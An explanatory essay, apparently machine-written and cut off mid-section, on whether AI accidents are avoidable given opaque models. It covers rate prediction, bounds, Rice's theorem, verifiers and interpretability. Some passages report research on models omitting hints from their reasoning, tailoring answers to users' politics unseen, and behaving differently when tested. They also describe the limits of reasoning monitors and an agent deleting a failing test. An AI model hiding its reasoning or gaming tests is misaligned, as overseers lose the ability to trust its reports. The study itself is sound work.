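# Can accidents from complex AI systems be avoided when their outputs are hard to predict?

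## What is the argument that AI accidents are hard to avoid?

An AI accident is unintended harm that arises from how people built, trained or used an AI system. If a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient falls ill, that is an accident, whereas a fraudster who has the same chatbot write scam letters is misusing it, because the harm is deliberate. Many researchers, and some of the companies that build AI, argue that accidents will be hard to avoid because AI systems are so complex, and so opaque even to their makers, that nobody can reliably predict what they will do. Some also argue that, because AI has progressed so fast, large unintended effects are a reasonable worry for the coming decades.

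Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers train modern AI models on data. They do not design them part by part.
2. As a result, even the developers have a poor understanding of the mechanisms inside a model.
3. Complex systems that people understand poorly behave in ways that nobody predicts.
4. Behaviour that nobody predicted causes accidents.
5. Powerful systems cause large accidents.

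"Behave" covers every output of a model, whether text, a decision, or an action the model takes through software tools. Actions matter more each year because companies now sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps, such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third and fourth are harder to judge because each can be true or false depending on what "predict" means. Whether the fifth is true depends on what people let the systems control.

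### How training produces a black box

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic operations. A network takes in a prompt as a string of numbers that stand for words, and it outputs a probability for each possible next word. The output also depends on numbers called parameters, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. A large model has billions of parameters, sometimes trillions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance, so they start with random ones.

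Training then improves the random values bit by bit. The model receives a snippet of text, such as "she put the kettle on the", and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the true next word is "stove" and the model gave it 2%, a separate algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each parameter would have made "stove" more probable, and shifts the parameter slightly in that direction. One might go from 0.5000 to 0.5001, another from −1.2000 to −1.2003. "Stove" now gets a little over 2%, and the process repeats with other snippets trillions of times. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs they approve of, but this too makes small adjustments to the same numbers, and nobody writes rules for which words to produce.

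If a food delivery app lets a customer leave a tip, a programmer wrote the code for that feature, and another programmer can find it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts this kind of software with AI systems, which he says are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. Developers choose the general layout of the network, the data and the training method, but the mechanisms inside the network form on their own.

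A developer can print every parameter of a model and record what each component of the network does while the model answers a prompt. But a parameter means nothing by itself. Its effect on an output depends on a vast number of other parameters, and a single component usually helps handle many unrelated concepts. Learning that one parameter is 0.5001 doesn't help anyone judge whether the model gives sound advice on drug doses. Even the complete set of parameters and recordings, as Quanta Magazine puts it, does not add up to an explanation, and it is of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

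Such a system is called a "black box" because people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its inner workings. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a study of opaque methods in science, notes that opacity can also come from restrictions on access, as when a company keeps a model secret. Secrecy is an obstacle for outsiders, but the second premise is about opacity that remains even with full access. Anthropic has every number in its own models, yet Amodei writes that his company cannot tell, at a precise level, why a model chooses one word over another.

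Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, has progressed since Amodei wrote, but the second premise still held in late 2026. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as a technology that humans "still struggle to understand fully". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, reported that leading AI developers admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them.

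### Published versions

The closest match to the five premises comes from AI Impacts, a research project that collects arguments about the future of AI. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) argues that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms, whereas AI developers take random systems and repeatedly modify them towards the behaviour they want. As a result, developers do not understand the mechanisms they end up with. The argument is that such systems are "more likely to produce undesired consequences" than well-understood ones, and that the consequences may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. The "x-risk" in the title is existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future.

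Grace and her co-authors themselves list two objections. The first is that developing technology without understanding it may not be so rare, with drug development as an example. The second is that even if opacity makes AI riskier than other technologies, the argument gives no reason to think the harm would be large enough to threaten humanity. The second objection seems right, because the argument depends on the condition "if such systems are powerful", and the earlier premises don't establish how powerful they are. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the claim that AI will have very large impacts as a separate argument. It also names people who have spoken favourably of eight of the ten arguments, but nobody for the one about black boxes.

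Amodei comes close to arguing that AI accidents are hard to avoid. He writes that because developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour they did not intend, and so struggle to rule it out. He also says that the unexpected behaviour seen by then had not become a major concern.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make a broader version of the argument under the heading "Accidents Are Hard to Avoid" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They compare AI with nuclear power. Nuclear reactors still have accidents, even though their engineers have a well-established theory and components tested to extremes. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has no such theory, and its products are not highly reliable. They also draw on the sociologist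 Charles Perrow's view that accidents are normal in complex systems, and add that serious flaws can stay hidden for years. For example, the program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than people do, but researchers attacking it discovered a weakness that let human amateurs beat it consistently.

Another of their cases fits the five premises less well. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to give helpful, uplifting responses, and while tidying their code they flipped the sign of the reward by mistake. Training then rewarded what it should have penalised, and overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. This was clearly an accident, but the flipped sign explains it completely, and nobody had to look inside the network to find the cause.

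The oldest of these accounts is *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It sorts accidents into three types of failure by how they come about, and illustrates them with invented but plausible cases.

- **Robustness.** The system receives unusual inputs and malfunctions. In the example, millions of Americans use a phone app that looks for skin cancer. Its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of Black patients die. The technical name for the cause is distribution shift: a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a model and those it meets in use.
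- **Specification.** The system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. A power company's software shifts production between plants to earn the most during a heat wave. Nobody told it to count wear on the equipment, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and cause blackouts.
- **Assurance.** People cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Software that directs New York's ambulances works superbly for two months, then on 1 January starts sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice and do nothing, since its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

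Only the ambulance case depends on the model being a black box. Anyone who compared the app's training photographs with its intended users could have seen the danger, and an engineer at the power company could have asked about the turbines. The fourth premise doesn't distinguish accidents that nobody could have predicted from those that nobody checked for. Ordinary care would prevent many of the second kind, even if the models stayed as opaque as they are.

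### More likely, sooner or later, or unpreventable?

People who accept the premises draw at least three conclusions from them, and often switch between these without saying so. The most modest is that accidents are more likely with AI than with a technology that people understand. Grace and her colleagues claim no more than this about how often accidents happen.

A stronger conclusion is that some serious accident will happen eventually. Hendrycks and colleagues call accidents "inevitable". Arnold and Toner argue that as AI systems spread and meet a wider range of conditions, "even the rarest potential malfunctions are bound to occur". If a system fails badly with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent of one another, the chance of at least one bad failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in a million, that chance is 63% after a million uses and above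 99.99% after ten million. But if engineers bring the rate down to one in a billion, the chance after ten million uses is only about 1%. How soon a serious accident is likely therefore depends on how rare the failure is and how much people use the system.

The claim that a serious accident will eventually happen does not imply that no precaution can prevent one. A precaution that cuts the failure rate a thousandfold prevents nearly all the accidents that would have happened without it, even if one still happens eventually. Researchers who call accidents inevitable also believe that precautions can prevent some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want organisations to concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes, and they cite operators of nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control who have avoided catastrophe. Arnold and Toner recommend several measures for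 governments, including a shared record of accidents and near misses like the one in American aviation.

The premises support different conclusions depending on what nobody can predict. A car insurer with 100,000 customers, for example, doesn't know which of them will crash next year, or on what day. It can't make a case prediction, a statement of what will happen in one particular instance. But it may be able to estimate from its records that about 4,000 customers will make a claim and that the average claim will cost £3,000. This is a rate prediction, which states how often something will go wrong over many instances but not when. The insurer can use it to set a price: £12 million in claims, or £120 per customer before its own costs. The policy may also cap the payout at £1 million per crash. This cap is a bound, a limit that the insurer's loss on a claim will not exceed, whatever happens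 in the crash.

Case prediction means predicting what an AI system will do with one particular input, and rate prediction means predicting how often it will fail over many uses. A bound is a limit that people have shown the system's behaviour will never exceed, whatever its exact output. For example, if a bank lets a model approve refunds but the bank's payment software rejects any refund above £50, the bank has a bound on the loss from each refund without needing to understand the model.

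The third premise is most convincing as a claim about predicting individual outputs, since no one can tell from reading a model's parameters how it will answer a new question. The fourth premise does not follow from this alone, because a company that cannot predict individual outputs can still avoid most accidents if it knows that harmful outputs are rare enough, or if a bound limits the harm they can do. Anyone who argues that opacity makes accidents hard to avoid therefore also has to show that rate predictions and bounds fail for AI.

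Predicting how often AI systems will fail and setting bounds on their errors seems difficult, though not impossible. An insurer's predicted accident rates hold only while next year's drivers resemble last year's, and AI has the same problem, called distribution shift, when the conditions a system meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. Arnold and Toner point out that checking a small sample of a model's decisions may show that it behaves acceptably on average, but gives no confidence about the extreme cases, which are the ones that cause deaths. Amodei says that developers cannot fully set limits on their models' behaviour, and that companies therefore keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses where a few mistakes could do great harm. He thinks better interpretability would help to set bounds on the possible errors.

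### Does the word "accident" excuse anyone?

Some people who worry a great deal about AI object to calling these disasters accidents at all. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the word absolves the people who built and released the system, when they "should have known better". He expects companies to release AI recklessly because they gain from it while others bear much of the risk. "Misuse" doesn't describe this either, since hardly anyone wants the disaster. He prefers to speak of structural risk, which he compares to climate change. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already asked analysts, in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, to look beyond accidents and misuse to the competitive pressures that shape AI and that AI shapes in turn. Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to treating accident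 and misuse as the only two options.

Several readers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. He also mentioned the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, which had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but maintained that a known side effect is not an accident.

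The replies are persuasive about the word "accident" itself. Someone can be to blame for a harm that nobody intended, such as harm that comes from negligence or from a side effect that a company knew about and tolerated. But Krueger is right that some writers use the term more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accident" for cases in which the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. It also excludes misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Under that definition, a careless developer could never have an accident, which is the sort of implication Krueger complains about.

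His best point is that failing to foresee the particular way a system went wrong "is no excuse". A developer who argues that nobody can predict a model's outputs is talking about case prediction, and responsibility seldom depends on that. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that using an unpredictable system may itself be negligent if the users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to lead to danger. For example, a hospital that knows its chatbot gives one patient in a thousand a dangerous answer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know which patient would receive one.

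## Why can a model's outputs not be worked out in advance?

The simplest way to find out how a model will answer a prompt is to run it. But a developer cannot run it on prompts that nobody has written yet, and should not test whether an agent will delete a customer's files by giving it access to those files. In such cases the developer has to predict the output instead. Computer scientists and AI safety researchers have given several reasons why nobody can do this in general, and some of these reasons prove much more than others.

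### Too many prompts to try

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ possible prompts of one token, 10¹⁰ of two tokens, and (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ of 20 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion 20-token prompts per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them by now. Most 20-token prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, and the same computer would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Real prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

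Nobody can test a model on every possible input. But a large number of inputs prevents prediction only when people also lack a rule that covers the untested ones, as they do with black boxes. A pocket calculator that adds two 20-digit numbers has about 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, yet anyone who can add can work out what it will display for any of them.

The number of possible inputs also doesn't prevent people from predicting how often a model will produce a given kind of output. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has about the same margin of error in Denmark as in India, because the margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

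### Randomness and wording

The software around a model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model outputs. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt one time in a thousand, a tester who runs that prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) warn in *BEAVER* that two runs of the same safety evaluation can reach different conclusions for this reason.

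Randomness is a weak argument against prediction, though. Developers can largely remove it by making the software always choose the most probable token. Even if they leave it in, random outcomes can occur at very steady rates, which casinos rely on to make money.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing a single word in a sentence with a synonym changed the language model GPT-2's top prediction for the next token in 21% of cases. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so that percentage is not a reliable estimate for current models. Some of the changes may also be harmless, such as predicting "large" instead of "big". Still, the experiment illustrates why a model that answers one version of a question well may answer a reworded version badly.

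### New conditions and feedback

Distribution shift, the difference between test conditions and real ones, limits what anyone can infer from a good test result. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, of the West University of Timișoara, trained small neural networks to recognise German road signs and then tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the types of sign that the countries share. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that one network correctly identified 96.5% of the German signs, 88.2% of the Belgian ones and 81.5% of the Chinese ones, so its error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones.

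Anyone who had relied on the German figure would have been badly wrong about China, but Eraşcu and Postovan easily measured the Chinese figure once they had Chinese signs. The remedy is to measure again, but this fails when nobody expected the new conditions or when the first failure is already a disaster.

An agent's outputs change some of its later inputs. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a shared drive. It renames a folder, a colleague's payroll script can no longer find the folder and sends an error message, and the agent reads the message and tries to repair the script. Even if a developer had a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, and the errors were independent, the chance of predicting all of 100 steps correctly would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A trial run doesn't solve this, because the test environment may not include the colleague's script.

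This difficulty is older than modern AI. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a 1993 passage by the computer scientist John Fox. Fox distinguished "closed" systems, whose designers can in principle know everything that affects them, from "open" ones, whose surroundings nobody can monitor completely. He thought all real systems are open to some degree.

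Feedback can also make a system easier to predict. A thermostat reacts to the room and the room reacts to the heating, so we can predict that the room will be at about 20°C this evening without knowing who will open a window or when. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes may be easier to predict for the same reason. So when there is feedback, we can't make a forecast by considering only the model, but we also can't tell just from the presence of feedback whether errors will grow or shrink.

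### Rice's theorem

Some writers appeal to a mathematical proof. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, opens his case with a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. "Behaviour" means what a program does when it runs, whatever its code looks like, and a behaviour is "non-trivial" if some programs have it and others don't.

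The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. This is called the halting problem. Suppose that a program H could always decide this. Then a program D could read the code of any program and use H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. D would run forever if the program stops, and stop if it doesn't. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

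Now suppose that someone has a perfect checker for a certain behaviour, such as printing the word DELETE.

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program Q that runs P on x, hides whatever P prints, and then prints DELETE.
3. If P stops on x, Q goes on to print DELETE. If P runs forever, Q never gets that far.
4. Ask the checker whether Q prints DELETE. Its answer also settles whether P stops on x.

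The checker would thus solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either. The same trick works for other non-trivial behaviours: instead of printing DELETE, Q ends by doing whatever the checker is supposed to detect. (If a program that runs forever and prints nothing already counts as having the behaviour, the argument applies to the lack of it.)

Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must work for every program, including programs that may run forever. A language model with a maximum length for prompts and responses is a single program that always stops. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and can accept only a finite number of prompts. A checker could eventually find out whether the model can ever print DELETE by trying every prompt. The number of prompts would make this take impractically long, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

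The theorem also allows a checker to answer "don't know", and people can still prove things about particular programs. MIRI says engineers have done this, at least in part, for software that includes flight control systems, pacemakers and operating system kernels. Turing and Alonzo Church ruled out a method that works for every algorithm, but they didn't rule out proofs about individual ones. The researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes, therefore go too far when they say Turing and Church showed that it is impossible to ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it.

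Rice's theorem matters more when a model writes software. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that no program can decide, for every piece of code, whether it is secure, so any automatic check of a model's code will miss some flaws, reject some good code or leave some cases undecided. A cautious company can reject any code its checker cannot prove safe.

### How much can verifiers prove?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a particular neural network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a range. The user supplies the network, the condition and the range, and the verifier searches for either a proof or an input that breaks the condition. Much of the research on verifiers concerns networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

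Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying exactly whether a ReLU network meets a condition on every allowed input is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly check whether a given input breaks the condition by running the network. It also means that a method that could quickly find such inputs, or rule them out, for every network would quickly solve a large class of other hard problems in logic, scheduling and elsewhere. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

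The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In this puzzle, called 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. One clause might be "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 0 if this clause holds and 1 if it fails. The network has a similar unit for each clause, plus units that exclude values between 0 and 1, and it outputs 1 minus the number of failed clauses. The output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving that it never reaches 1 proves that the puzzle has none.

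NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 ReLUs each. Every ReLU is either on or off, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In early work on these networks, some proofs took days and some never finished. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases at VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verifiers, with less than two minutes for each.

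They managed this by working with ranges instead of trying every combination. If x lies between 2 and 3, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 5) must output something between 0 and 1. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer through the network. If the final range satisfies the condition, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, for example by treating the cases where a unit is on and where it is off separately, and tries again.

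The 2026 winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the contest, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. A selection of its results, from Ladner and colleagues, gives an idea of what is feasible:

| Network | Parameters | Condition to prove | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets a set condition over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
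| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| Small image transformers | about 70,000 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |

The tool did much better on a network with 138 million parameters than on ones with 70,000, so size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The small networks are transformers, the type used in today's chatbots, and contain operations that are harder to enclose in tight ranges than ReLUs are. The contest also left out the easiest transformer cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the test's designers say it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

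The conditions are also modest. Most require that a slight change in the input does not change the output much. The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot's work, because one version of it recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a robot. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that processes those numbers. α,β-CROWN found a violation in 662 of the 1,080 cases.

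Ladner and Althoff could verify parts of language models, but they report that verifying a whole one is not yet possible. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did check the predictions of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from end to end. They checked whether its behaviour stays the same when the numbers that represent each token shift by 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. These shifts are too small for a user to cause by typing something different. The end-to-end results also depend partly on estimates from samples, with a safety margin added.

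Verifiers have improved quickly and may keep improving. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work on Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. But even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to state the condition in mathematical terms. That is easy for a condition like "the label stays the same", but nobody has a complete formal definition of a harmful answer.

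### Computational irreducibility

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them or simulate every step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

Peter Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, uses the idea to argue against relying on interpretability for safety. Park thinks large neural networks resemble biological systems more than astronomical ones. Ecologists struggle to predict how an ecosystem will react to an invasive species because so many parts interact and the species creates new situations. If an advanced AI agent and its surroundings form a system of this kind, Park argues, the most efficient way to learn what the agent will do is to run it in that exact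 environment, even for someone who knows its internal computations in detail. Park thinks the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, failed for this reason.

The argument is plausible for detailed predictions, but it rests on an analogy, and nobody has proved that large language models are irreducible. The Human Brain Project is also weak evidence, because neuroscientists had other complaints about it, including that it had sidelined the researchers who study thought and behaviour. A developer can easily copy a model and run it ahead of time, which nobody can do with an ecosystem. For a chatbot that takes no actions, having to run the model to find out what it will output is often only a small inconvenience.

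A system can be irreducible in its details and still have predictable broad behaviour. No one can track every molecule in a bicycle tyre, but anyone who knows the volume, temperature and amount of air can calculate the pressure. A forester may not know which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy but can still have a good idea of the mix of species in the whole forest. Park's own post includes both kinds of example. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who showed that some irreducible programs, of the simple grid type that inspired Wolfram, become predictable when one ignores the small-scale details.

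Park accepts that coarse predictions are possible but expects them to be few and limited. Averaging works for a gas because it has an enormous number of similar molecules, whereas an ecosystem has fewer parts and local accidents matter more. The same worry is reasonable for AI agents, since one unusual action can do a lot of damage without affecting the average. Interpretability could still help, though. A reader who replied to Park pointed out that researchers don't need to forecast every action to learn something important from a model's internals, such as whether it checks if it is being tested and behaves differently when it is not. It would take experiments to find out whether they can do this reliably, since irreducibility doesn't imply an answer either way.

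### Predicting a system that is smarter than you

Yampolskiy also gives his own argument that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its ultimate goals. He supposes that a person could accurately predict all of the system's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be just as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

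The proof works only if the person has no help. Someone with a copy of the system and a computer could run the copy and read off its decision without being clever. Even for an unaided person, the proof shows only that some decisions will come as a surprise. A hospital receptionist can't do a surgeon's job but can correctly predict that the surgeon will wash their hands before operating. Yampolskiy says explicitly that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and repeats this in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

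Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, uses chess to explain what remains predictable. An amateur playing a chess master cannot predict the master's moves, because an amateur who could would play as well as the master. Yet the amateur can be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky describes this as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, likewise did not know which move it would choose next, but they knew that it would try to win.

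The chess example gives only limited reassurance about AI. The amateur knows what the master wants, but developers are often unsure what goals training has given a model. Even when the goal is clear, predicting the result doesn't help much in predicting what happens on the way. An amateur who knows they will lose still doesn't know which of their pieces the master will take. Many accidents are side effects of this kind, where an agent finishes its task but wrecks something else in the process.

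Chess also shows how a limit can hold against a stronger player. However surprising Deep Blue's plan, it could not move a rook diagonally, because the move would not have counted. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, since a limit on what a system can do may hold even if nobody can predict its choices within that limit. His better argument is that people know only some of the rules of the real world, unlike those of chess. A very capable system might get round a restriction in a way its designers had never thought of, particularly if it involves persuading a person.

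### Rates and bounds without case prediction

Case prediction therefore fails in general, because no one can reliably predict a model's output for a new input without running it, and an agent's trial run may differ from its real use. None of these arguments rules out predicting rates or establishing bounds. Predicting a rate requires a representative sample of the conditions in which people will use the model, and establishing a bound requires either a proof about the model or a restriction enforced from outside it.

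Wadhwa and colleagues have shown how to bound the rate at which a model gives acceptable responses, for much larger models than the VNN-COMP verifiers can handle. Their program, BEAVER, takes a prompt and a checker that judges complete responses, for instance by searching for private email addresses. It builds a tree of the responses the model could give and keeps extending the most probable unfinished one. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so BEAVER can add up how much probability it has accounted for. If the acceptable responses it has found total 70% and the unacceptable ones 10%, the remaining 20% is undecided. The chance of an acceptable response is therefore between 70% and 90%, although BEAVER cannot predict which response the model will give next.

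They tried it on five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, looking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of an acceptable response fell below a chosen threshold. With the same computing budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random samples. They then drew prompts at random from a collection designed to provoke bad behaviour. For every model and every type of harm, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky. That figure does not apply to ordinary users' prompts and covers only harms the checker can recognise.

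## Does interpretability research make a model's behaviour predictable?

If interpretability research could fully explain how a model works inside, the argument's second premise would no longer hold. Nobody has such an explanation for a large model, so the practical question is whether partial knowledge of how a model works helps people predict things that they could not have predicted from the outside. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is not clear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss.

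### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it requires no special tools, so it is an attractive substitute for looking inside the network. If an agent writes "the test keeps failing, so I'll delete it", a supervisor may be able to stop it before it deletes the test. But the reasoning is itself an output of the model, and it can leave out whatever determined the answer.

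Researchers check for such omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a professor I know thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 openly available models with six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The share of such cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

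These percentages are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. What a supervisor finds also depends on which text they read. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions the further problem that some models settle on an answer early and then keep generating reasoning that is only for show.

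Agents get much of their information through tools, for example when they open a file or search an inbox. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether getting information this way changes what a model's reasoning reveals. In one scenario, a county board is voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can see signs of the user's politics. Whenever the model's answer followed the user's politics, they checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the signs came through a tool than when they were in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's politics from raw material, such as emails, than when they had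 a summary.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the user's politics, and the reasoning mentions this in 40% of those cases. Then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of all its answers follow the user's politics without the reasoning mentioning it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages.

A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so these experiments may understate how informative its reasoning is on hard tasks, where it needs the written steps to reach an answer. Young also cites researchers who think incomplete reasoning can still be very useful for monitoring. An alarming line in the reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

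### Looking inside the network

While a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The activations change with each prompt, while the network's parameters stay the same. Most interpretability methods look for meaningful patterns in the activations.

The simplest method is a probe. A researcher might collect 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, record the activations that each produces at one layer, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

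score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A probe can show that the activations contain some piece of information, though the model may not use it.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. They are needed because a network represents more concepts than it has components, so a component rarely has a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that describes the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. Its training minimises

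‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x from the features, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets how heavily to penalise active features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features at once. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

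Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another from layer to layer. To check whether a feature has the effect they suspect, researchers strengthen, weaken or replace it and let the rest of the network run as usual. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that turns activations into ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than lists of features.

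### From a feature to an answer

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

A much simpler, hypothetical network, in which only two features affect the answer, shows how this leads to a prediction. "Texas" adds 3 points to the scores of Austin and Houston, and "capital" adds 4 points to Austin and Sacramento. Austin then has 7 points, Sacramento 4 and Houston 3. Language models turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results, so Austin gets e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁴ + e³), or about 94%.

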